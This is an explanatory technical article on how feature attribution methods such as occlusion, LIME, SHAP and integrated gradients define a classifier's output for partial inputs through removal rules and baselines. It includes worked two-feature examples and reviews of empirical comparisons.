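# Baselines, masking and marginalisation: how feature attribution gives a classifier partial inputs

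## Why a classifier has no defined output for part of an input

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a trained machine learning model by giving each feature of the input a score. The score measures how much the feature contributed to the output and in which direction. A feature may be an applicant's income, a word in an email or a patch of pixels in a photograph. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives the example of a model that makes loan decisions, where the scores measure how much each fact about an applicant contributed to the decision on that applicant.

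People use such scores to decide whether to rely on a model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a text classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the classifier was using words unrelated to either subject, but the attributions for one prediction did. The words that scored highest were "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class.

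Many attribution methods score features by removing them. If the output falls sharply when a word is removed, the word mattered. But a standard classifier computes its output from a complete list of values, so it cannot simply leave a feature out. Whoever designs the method has to choose what to put in its place, and the scores depend on that choice.

### Subsets of features

Removing features one at a time can mislead. For example, a model might output 1 if at least one of two binary features equals 1, and receive an input where both do. If we assume for now that removing a feature means setting it to 0, removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1. Each feature therefore gets a score of zero, even though removing both changes the output to 0.

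Removing features one at a time can also give them too much credit, as it does when the model is a product. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1) as their running example. If zero stands for an absent feature, removing either one takes the output from 1 to 0. Each feature is then credited with the whole output, and the credits add up to 2. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) makes the general point that the relevance of a variable depends on which other variables are already known. A method that accounts for this needs the model's score for many, perhaps all, subsets of the features.

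The classifier is a function $f$ that maps a complete input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to a number, usually the score or probability of one class. Let $D = \{1, \dots, d\}$ be the set of all features. For a subset $S$ of $D$, the features in $S$ are the kept features, with values $x_S$, and the rest are the withheld features. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the features in $S$ are available. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where the "characteristic function" $v$ gives the payoff that each coalition of players can secure by itself. Features correspond to players, and subsets to coalitions.

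### What the classifier fixes and what it leaves open

With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets, but $f$ determines the value of only the full set $D$, where $v(D) = f(x)$. For any smaller subset $S$, $f(x_S)$ is undefined, just as $a + b$ has no value when only $a$ is known. With ten features, the model determines one of the 1,024 values, and a convention has to define the other 1,023.

An ordinary classifier processes a zero, a black pixel or an empty cell as a value like any other, not as a missing one. A zero in the income column describes an applicant with no income, and black pixels can be part of a photograph of a black dog. The classifier also needs a fixed number of values. The image network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* takes 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels, and it cannot compute an output without all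 150,528 numbers. In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) train networks to play Connect Four with some of the colours hidden, and write that for a standard classifier it is "unclear how partial input should be realised".

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines a *subset function* $F(x, S)$, which takes an input $x$ and a subset $S$ of its features. It must give the same result for any two inputs that agree on the features in $S$, so the withheld values have no effect. A subset function is a *subset extension* of $f$ if it agrees with $f$ when all features are present, so that $F(x, D) = f(x)$, where $D$ is the set of all features. For a fixed input $x$, the value function for the prediction is $v(S) = F(x, S)$.

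These conditions are weak. The first requires $v(\emptyset)$, the value with everything withheld, to be the same for every input, and $v(\{1\})$ to depend only on $x_1$. The second fixes $v(D)$. Neither ties the remaining values to the model. For a real-valued score, setting $v(S) = 7$ for every incomplete subset would satisfy both definitions.

Most methods avoid that sort of arbitrariness by only ever running $f$ on complete inputs. They keep $x_S$, fill the gap with stand-in values $Z$, and average the results:

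$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S, Z)\,].$$

In practice this means drawing a value of $Z$, splicing it into the input beside the kept values, running the classifier, and repeating until the average settles. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, use this form to analyse several methods at once. The distribution of $Z$ is the removal rule. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) has the same formula and describes the distribution as what defines "the semantics of feature absence", which seems right, since the classifier itself has no notion of absence for the rule to match. The rules in common use are these:

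- Fixed values: $Z$ always comes from one reference input, the baseline, such as all zeros or a uniformly grey image.
- Marginal distribution: $Z$ follows the joint distribution of the withheld features in the data, whatever the kept values happen to be.
- Product of marginals: each withheld feature follows its own distribution in the data independently of the others, so correlations among the withheld features vanish as well.
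- Uniform distribution: each withheld feature is equally likely to take any value in its range.
- Conditional distribution: $Z$ follows the distribution of the withheld features among cases that share the kept values $x_S$.
- Generative filling: a second model, trained to complete partial images or texts, produces $Z$ from the kept part.

The Shapley-based method SHAP most commonly uses the marginal rule, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026).

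Some approaches fall outside the formula because they do not fill the gap and rerun the same ordinary classifier. They instead train a surrogate model to reproduce the classifier's output from partly hidden inputs, train the classifier from the start with features missing, or train a separate model for every subset of features. Other procedures, such as blurring part of a photograph, are treated as removal but leave some information in place. A mountain can still be recognisable after heavy blurring, so the result still depends on the pixels that were meant to be removed. Covert and colleagues argue for this reason that blurring does not fully remove features.

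### The Shapley value

Suppose that a rule has supplied all $2^d$ values. A reader wants $d$ scores. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game, gets from one to the other by a simple procedure. Start with no features, add them one at a time in a random order, and note how much $v$ changes when feature $i$ joins. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average of that change over all orders:

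$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change when $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$, $(d - |S| - 1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, and $d!$ orders in total.

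This fixes both of the earlier failures. The feature added first gets credit for the whole output in the "at least one" model, and the feature added last gets it in the product model. Averaged over the two possible orders, each feature gets 1/2 in both models.

Exact computation needs all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, which becomes impractical as $d$ grows. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses sampling to make the idea practical for individual predictions.

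Three properties of the Shapley value matter for attribution:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the model's actual output and the value with everything withheld.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same change to $v$ whenever they join the same subset get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.

With a fourth, additivity (the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each), these properties single out the Shapley value. No other way of dividing the total satisfies all four. The proof, which Sarpong and Commey sketch, is short. For a set of features $T$, take the value function that equals 1 if $S$ contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise. The dummy property gives nothing to features outside $T$, and symmetry and efficiency then give every member of $T$ an equal share, $1/|T|$. Any value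 function that starts from $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a weighted sum of such functions, so additivity settles every other case. (Where $v(\emptyset)$ is not zero, one subtracts it first.)

The theorem is often cited as a reason to prefer Shapley-based attributions. It is a good reason to prefer them for summarising $v$, but it doesn't determine how $v$ should be defined. Sarpong and Commey call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in this kind of attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the many ways to define $v$ make the uniqueness result meaningless as a justification for any one attribution, because two people can both compute "the" Shapley value for the same model and input and get very different scores. The properties also hold for $v$ and need not carry over to $f$. A feature that the model ignores is a dummy in $f$, but it may still change $v$ if the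 removal rule lets its value influence what fills the other gaps.

### Where the removal rule enters occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Covert and colleagues found 26 published explanation methods that work by removing features, and described each by three choices: the removal rule, the model behaviour to track, and the summary. The behaviour may be the prediction for one input, the error on that input, or the average error over a whole dataset. The summary condenses the values for many subsets of features into scores or a short list of important features. Any removal rule can be used with any behaviour and any summary, and in their experiments they built more than 60 new methods from new combinations.

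Occlusion is the simplest of the well-known methods. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the most likely label became "tennis ball". If the features are patches, and a patch is removed by covering it with the grey square, the score of patch $i$ is $v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$.

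Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". For an image, LIME divides the picture into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), greys out random selections of them, and runs the classifier on each altered picture. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are present, giving more weight to altered pictures that are closer to the original and keeping only a limited number of superpixels. The linear model's coefficients are the superpixels' attribution scores. The filler is again grey, but the scores are based on many subsets of superpixels.

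SHAP, or "Shapley additive explanations", assigns each feature its Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, so they replace the undefined $f(x_S)$ with the model's expected output given the kept features, which is the conditional rule. Because this expectation is hard to compute, they then assume that the features are independent, which turns the conditional rule into the marginal rule. The name SHAP has therefore covered both removal rules from the beginning.

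| Method | Removal rule | Model behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fixed value (grey or zero) | Prediction for one input | Remove one feature at a time |
| LIME, for images | Fixed value (grey) | Prediction for one input | Coefficients of a fitted linear model |
| SHAP | Conditional or marginal distribution | Prediction for one input | Shapley value |

The three summaries are closer relatives than the table suggests. Covert and colleagues show that fitting a linear model, without LIME's penalty on complexity, reproduces the other two if one picks the right weights. Put all the weight on the full input and on the inputs with a single feature missing, and the coefficients are the occlusion scores. Weight each subset by

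$$\frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}$$

and they are the Shapley values, a result that Lundberg and Lee had already used to compute SHAP by regression. (The formula is infinite for the empty and the full subset, which means that the fit must match those two values exactly.)

All three methods summarise the same kind of list, the values $v(S)$, which the removal rule has already determined. This makes it hard to interpret a direct comparison between, for example, LIME and SHAP on the same photograph. If their results differ, the cause may be how they weight subsets, or that one filled the gaps with grey and the other with pieces of other photographs.

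### A two-feature example

A very small case is enough to separate the rules. Let there be two binary features with these probabilities in the data:

| | $x_2 = 1$ | $x_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each feature equals 1 in 50% of cases, and the two agree in 80% of cases. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which returns the first feature and ignores the second. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which the model outputs 1.

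*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses nearly the same example, except that its two features always agree. Here they differ a fifth of the time, so all four combinations occur in the data, and changing a 0 to a 1 never creates a combination missing from the data. Any differences between the rules in this example therefore do not come from unseen combinations.

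With two features there are only two orders, and the Shapley formula reduces to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\bigr].$$

In each line, the first bracket applies when the feature is added first, and the second when it is added last. The model gives $v(\{1,2\}) = f(1,1) = 1$. The other three values, $v(\emptyset)$, $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$, are undefined until someone chooses a removal rule.

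Adding the two lines gives $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1 - v(\emptyset)$, so the value with everything withheld sets the total credit. Subtracting the second from the first gives $\phi_1 - \phi_2 = v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$, so the two single-feature values determine its split between the features. Occlusion would use only the single-feature values, with a score of $1 - v(\{2\})$ for the first feature and $1 - v(\{1\})$ for the second. The model never uses the second feature, but that feature's Shapley value is zero only if the rule makes $v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$ equal to $1 - v(\emptyset)$.

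## Replacing features with fixed reference values

The simplest removal rule needs one complete input $b$, the baseline. Kept features have their real values, and withheld features take theirs from $b$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}),$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the withheld features. Each subset takes one run of the classifier, since there is nothing to average over, and the rule requires no data apart from the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi call the Shapley values of this $v$ *Baseline Shapley*.

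The two-feature example has the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the input (1, 1). With the baseline $b = (0, 0)$, the missing values are $v(\emptyset) = f(0,0) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = f(1,0) = 1$ and $v(\{2\}) = f(0,1) = 0$. The attributions are then

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.$$

The feature that the model uses gets all the credit, whatever the data and however strongly the two features are correlated. If $f$ does not use a feature, swapping its real value for its baseline value cannot change the output, so a dummy in $f$ is always a dummy in $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. The model used only three of them, and Baseline Shapley gave the other seven a score of zero.

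They also prove a uniqueness theorem that refers to $f$ itself as well as $v$. When features are continuous, infinitely many methods have the four properties that single out the ordinary Shapley value. Under some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only one that also has two more. The first is that a feature's units and zero point do not affect its score (affine scale invariance). The second is that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature never lowers its score (demand monotonicity). The theorem takes the baseline as given, so it does not help in choosing one.

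### Features that equal their baseline

Suppose the input to explain is (0, 0) and the baseline is still (0, 0). All four values of $v$ equal $f(0,0) = 0$, so the attributions are (0, 0). The model returned 0 because the first feature was 0, yet that feature's attribution is 0. With the baseline (1, 1), the attributions for the same prediction are (−1, 0).

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, so they can only explain how the prediction for $x$ differs from the prediction for the baseline $b$. A feature with $x_i = b_i$ has the same value whether it is kept or withheld, so its score is zero even if the model relies on it heavily.

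*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, uses blood sugar to illustrate the problem. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, so it predicts a high risk for a patient whose level is 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zeros baseline, blood sugar gets an attribution score of zero for that prediction. The baseline also distorts other patients' scores, because it compares them with someone whose blood sugar is fatally low. A normal reading could then get a large score for lowering the risk.

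In photographs, black pixels also never receive any attribution when the baseline is black. In one of the article's examples, the attributions for "killer whale" miss the black parts of the whale. A baseline of another constant colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

In medicine, the values a baseline hides can be the signs of disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus. In some disorders the normal pressure waves are absent, so the recorded values are low. A zero baseline matches those values and suppresses their attribution, even though a doctor would look for them when making a diagnosis.

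The problem is larger when data consist mostly of zeros. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examines features that a sparse autoencoder extracts by separating a neural network's internal activity into components. About 87% of the values are zero, so the study uses the mean of 100 training examples as its baseline for integrated gradients, a method that follows a path from the baseline to the input.

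A user may also want a feature to get zero credit. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that someone refused a loan probably needs an explanation in terms of things they can change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets zero credit, and the whole difference goes to features such as education.

### The common baselines and what they take for granted

Any complete input can serve as $b$. These are the usual choices:

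| Baseline | What a withheld feature becomes | What this treats as absence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None of the quantity |
| Mean or median | The average or middle value in the data | A typical case |
| Constant colour | Black, grey or white | A blank area |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the real image | A loss of detail |
| Noise | A random value, from the whole valid range or near the real value | A meaningless signal |
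| Farthest valid image | The end of the pixel's range farther from its real value | The largest possible change |

Zero is the most common choice, and its meaning depends on how the data was coded. For a linear model, Baseline Shapley gives feature $i$ the score $\beta_i(x_i - b_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is its coefficient and $b_i$ its baseline value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a model whose features are height, weight and gender. With a baseline of zero, if men are coded as 1 and the coefficient is −10, a man's gender gets a score of −10. If women are coded as 1 instead, the coefficient becomes +10 and a man's gender gets a score of 0, although the two models make identical predictions. Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the baseline is converted along with the data. A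 baseline of zero degrees, for example, is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit.

The mean avoids this problem. If half the people in the data are men, a man's gender scores −5 under either coding. But the mean of a yes-or-no feature describes nobody; as Chen and colleagues point out, the dataset contains no one who is half male and half female. With many continuous features, too, a case that is average in every respect may never occur. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns about mean states of this kind in physical systems. The median usually gives a real value for each feature, but there may still be nobody with that combination of values.

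Many programs first standardise the data by subtracting each feature's mean, which makes zero and the mean the same baseline. This matters for *RISE* (2018), short for "randomized input sampling for explanation", which dims random parts of an image to zero. It runs the classifier on thousands of these masked images and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is kept. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, note that RISE applies its masks after preprocessing. In the classifier they used, preprocessing subtracts an average colour, so setting a pixel to zero gives it that colour, not black.

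Occlusion and LIME for images also cover parts of the picture with a single colour, usually grey. The grey patch may itself affect the classifier's prediction, even though it looks neutral to a person. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that masks pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when a tumour remained visible.

The last three baselines in the table do not consistently deny credit to pixels of one colour, but each has its own drawback. Blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so smooth areas get little credit and edges get a lot. The blur also has to be strong. Earlier work had used standard deviations of 3 or 5 pixels, which Brunke and colleagues found could leave the probability of the original class well above zero, so they used 10. Noise can match a real pixel by chance, in which case that pixel gets no credit.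 Averaging over many random baselines reduces this effect.

Using the farthest valid image as the baseline guarantees that every pixel changes. Each colour value becomes 0 or its maximum, whichever is farther from the original value, producing a harsh negative of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues remark that this baseline contains a lot of information about the original. It is therefore hard to see in what sense the original pixels are missing.

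### How much the choice changes the result

Brunke and colleagues ran RISE on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with black, grey, white, blurred and zero-after-preprocessing baselines. Because RISE uses random masks, they first checked how stable its maps are by running it three times per image. Each run used 32,768 masks, four times the number in the original RISE experiments on this type of network. The three maps agreed to within a set threshold for only 389 of 1,000 images. The researchers compared the baselines only on images with stable maps, so the random masks are unlikely to have caused the differences between baselines.

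Those differences could be large. Changing the baseline changed how many people were highlighted in one photograph, and moved the emphasis from a bird's left wing to its feet in another. Both photographs were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they do not indicate how often it occurs.

*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) is the early comparison of baselines for tabular data. It combined four attribution methods with six baselines: a constant, blur, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, the most distant observation in the data, and an expected value from a sample of the training data. The five datasets covered movement sensors, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam and reoffending (COMPAS). For each combination, Haug and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured how far the classifier's performance fell. A steep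 fall suggests that the attributions identified features that matter.

No baseline was best everywhere. The constant, the blur, the Gaussian noise and the expected value did about equally well on average, while uniform noise and the most distant observation often did little or no better than a random comparison. Haug and colleagues suggest that the weaker baselines lie too far from the data, and that the most distant observation may be an outlier.

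The constant did well, but the experiment standardised the continuous features, so for them a constant of zero is the average case. The result is little evidence about using zero blood sugar in the original units. The blur is an odd choice for a table, because columns have no natural neighbours. Haug and colleagues shuffled the columns 1,000 times and averaged the results, and unsurprisingly the outcome was almost identical to the constant. The classifiers were also small (a support vector machine and a network with one hidden layer), partly because deeper networks tend to smooth out the noise that the test adds.

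More recent results make a universal ranking of baselines look unlikely. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a quality score where higher is better. Standard integrated gradients scored 0.156 with zero, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The order was reversed for the paper's own variant, which takes a different path from the baseline to the input and scored 0.345 with zero, 0.325 with the mean colour and 0.314 with a blurred copy.

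Tests may also fail to separate baselines that give clearly different explanations. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains neural networks that model physical processes, such as flow through a porous material. It compares a zero baseline with the mean of each sample. The zero baseline measures what a region contributes compared with nothing being there, while the mean measures the effect of the region's departures from the average. The two gave very different attributions for the same flow problem, but their faithfulness scores did not differ meaningfully. The paper recommends reporting the baseline together with the attribution, which seems the least a reader should expect. If both baselines pass the test, the choice between them has to depend on the question the explanation is meant to answer.

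### Baselines that are neutral for the decision

An attribution often has to explain why a prediction fell on one side of a threshold. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) therefore look for a baseline $b$ with $f(b) = \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the output at which the decision changes. Their method is for ordinary feed-forward networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs).

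A bank might refuse applicants whose predicted probability of default is above 0.5. For an applicant at 0.8, a neutral baseline with an output of 0.5 gives scores that add up to 0.3, the amount by which the applicant exceeds the cut-off. If an all-zeros baseline had an output of 0.1, the scores would add up to 0.7, but 0.4 of that would be the difference between the baseline and the cut-off, which does not explain the refusal.

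A great many inputs can lie exactly on the threshold. Izzo and colleagues narrow them down as follows for a network with a single layer:

1. Choose a percentile $p$. Set each feature with a positive coefficient to the $p$-th percentile of its own distribution, and each feature with a negative coefficient to the $(100 - p)$-th.
2. Start at $p = 0$, which gives the lowest output among these candidates, and raise $p$ in small steps.
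3. Stop when the output is close enough to $\alpha$. If the features and the model are continuous, and the model can produce $\alpha$ at all, some $p$ will reach it.

This makes every feature about equally favourable. It excludes, for example, a baseline applicant who reaches 0.5 through a very high income and equally large debts. For deeper networks, the procedure works backwards from the output, treats each node as a small single-layer network, and produces a set of baselines. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

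Izzo and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on credit-card defaults. As they removed features, only the neutral baseline brought the model's output steadily to 50:50 on both. That is weak evidence, because a neutral baseline ends at 50:50 by construction. In a second test, they replaced the top-ranked features with averages and retrained the model. The neutral baseline did best on the credit-card data, but on the synthetic data it did worse than averaging over many baselines drawn from the data.

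A neutral baseline does not have to be a realistic input, and sometimes no realistic neutral baseline exists. For example, the two-feature model outputs only 0 or 1 on real data. A neutral output of 0.5 would require $x_1 = 0.5$, which a binary feature never takes.

*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) adds two conditions to neutrality. The baseline should lie within the range of the data, and of the points on the decision boundary in that range, it should be the one closest to the input being explained. The paper's search algorithm starts from an example and checks which class the model favours. It then moves towards a randomly chosen example of the other class, taking smaller steps as the output approaches 0.5, and repeats this process until it reaches the boundary. The user runs the algorithm many times and picks the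 boundary point nearest to the input.

The reason for the third condition is geometric. The line from the nearest boundary point to the input meets the boundary at a right angle, so it initially follows the direction in which the model's output changes fastest. Every feature then moves in the direction that favours the predicted class. In the experiments, integrated gradients gave only positive scores with these baselines, but both positive and negative scores with baselines farther away.

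A person can have features that count against the predicted class, and an explanation that never shows them is incomplete. Morasso and colleagues therefore go too far when they regard the positive scores as a sign of reliability.

The evidence is also narrow, because all the data were synthetic and integrated gradients was the only attribution method used. The datasets ranged from two-feature point clouds to simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information.

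*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) instead learns the baseline values from the model's behaviour. One of its tests used a decision tree whose structure reveals the correct Shapley values. Shapley values computed with the learned baselines were closer to the correct ones than those computed with the alternatives.

### Baselines from a rival class

With more than two classes, people often want to know why the model chose A and not B. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for apples, oranges and bananas. Roundness helps to explain why a picture is classified as an apple, but not why it is classified as an apple rather than an orange. A black baseline contains neither fruit, so it cannot separate the two questions.

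Their baseline is the closest realistic image that the classifier assigns to the rival class $c$. In mathematical form, it minimises

$$\|x - b\| - \log R(b) - \log f_c(b),$$

where $R(b)$ is the probability that $b$ is a realistic image and $f_c(b)$ is the classifier's probability for the rival class. The first term keeps the baseline similar to the input, the second keeps it realistic, and the third puts it in the right class. A generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, finds an approximate solution. To explain why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, it keeps the C-shaped stroke that both digits share, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The shared stroke equals its baseline and gets almost no credit, so the zero-credit property now does useful work.

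In the two-feature example, the closest input to (0, 0) with the opposite output is (1, 0). With (1, 0) as the baseline, the attributions become (−1, 0), so the first feature gets credit that it did not get with the zero baseline.

Shih and colleagues measured the effect on pictures made by pasting objects onto background scenes. If two classes share an object and differ only in the scene, the attributions should fall on the scene, and vice versa. The score is the average attribution in the shared area divided by the average in the area that differs, so lower is better. Integrated gradients scored 1.59 overall with a zero baseline, 0.85 with the nearest training image of the rival class, and 0.75 with the generated image. When only the scene differed, the generated baseline scored 1.03, against 2.44 for zero, so even the best baseline put slightly more attribution per pixel on the shared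 object than on the scene.

The generator has to be trained with the classifier being explained. When Shih and colleagues trained it with a separate classifier instead, the baselines looked much the same. But the attribution maps hardly changed after they randomised the weights of the classifier being explained, so the maps were not specific to that classifier.

Medical researchers have adopted the same idea, with "healthy" as the rival class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains tumour predictions on microscope slides by drawing the baseline from slides without tumours. It rejects a vector of zeros because that may carry an unintended meaning in the model's internal representation, and it rejects the dataset mean because the mean tends to favour the more common class.

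Geiger and colleagues generate a healthy version of each patient's own scan as the baseline, so that the attributions reflect how the scan differs from a normal one. They measured how much of the attribution fell outside the area annotators had marked as diseased. Compared with a zero baseline, the best generated baselines reduced that share from 85% to 72% for manometry, from 92% to 85% for chest X-rays and from 65% to 60% for brain scans. Healthy scans from other patients did not work as well, because they differ from the input in ways unrelated to the disease.

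Most of the attribution still fell outside the marked area in all three cases. Some of that may be error, but the classifier may also use information from elsewhere in the scan.

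## Integrated gradients and the path from a baseline

Baseline Shapley switches each feature from its baseline value to its real value in a single step. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, instead moves all the features together, a little at a time. With a black baseline, the photograph starts black and brightens evenly until it looks like the original. At the halfway point, every pixel has half its real value, so features can be partly present rather than simply present or absent.

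The score of a feature depends on how strongly the output responds to that feature during the change. For a baseline $b$ and an input $x$, it is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far. The partial derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ alone changes. The integral averages this rate over the path, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the feature's total change. As with Baseline Shapley, a feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero.

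The method works only for models that have gradients, such as neural networks, but it takes little computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients usually needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a Shapley estimate takes 10,000 runs of the network to follow a single order of features, and it averages over many orders.

### Saturation and completeness

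Using only the gradient at the input would take even less computation, but a network's output often stops responding once the evidence for a class is strong enough, which is known as saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a score based on it would be 0, even though moving from a baseline of 0 raised the output from 0 to 1. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 in $x$ gives the correct score of 1.

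Image classifiers can behave the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the output of an ImageNet network along such a path. The correct class's score rises early and then flattens, and the large gradients occur near the baseline. Much of the attribution for a photograph can therefore come from faint versions of it.

As in Baseline Shapley, the scores always add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. To see why it holds here, write $g(\alpha) = f(b + \alpha(x - b))$ for the output along the path. By the chain rule,

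$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(b)$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores.

A program approximates the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points, and completeness also provides a way to check this approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(b)$ and increasing $m$ if the two do not roughly match. For most of their networks, 20 to 300 points brought the approximation within 5%, but a translation model needed 100 to 1,000 because it was highly nonlinear.

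A match shows only that the total is accurate. Errors in individual scores can cancel out, and a bad baseline can pass the check as easily as a good one.

### How the baseline and the path divide the credit

The product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1) shows how much the baseline matters. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the gradient for $x_2$ is $x_1$. From the baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, so

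$$\phi_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 0.5.$$

From the baseline (1, 0), the path runs through $(1, \alpha)$, and the scores become

$$\phi_1 = (1 - 1)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 1\,d\alpha = 1.$$

The model outputs 0 at both baselines, so the total credit is 1 either way and only its split among the features changes. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, and both baselines here meet that condition. They also want the baseline to represent a complete absence of signal, which the user has to judge from what the features mean.

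The scores also depend on the path, although any smooth path from $b$ to $x$ gives scores that satisfy completeness, because their total depends only on the two ends. If the path from (0, 0) raises one feature after the other, the feature raised last gets all the credit, so the scores are (0, 1) or (1, 0) depending on the order. Baseline Shapley averages the scores over all such paths, which gives (0.5, 0.5).

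This average happens to agree with the straight line for the product, but not for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). On the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 0.5, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

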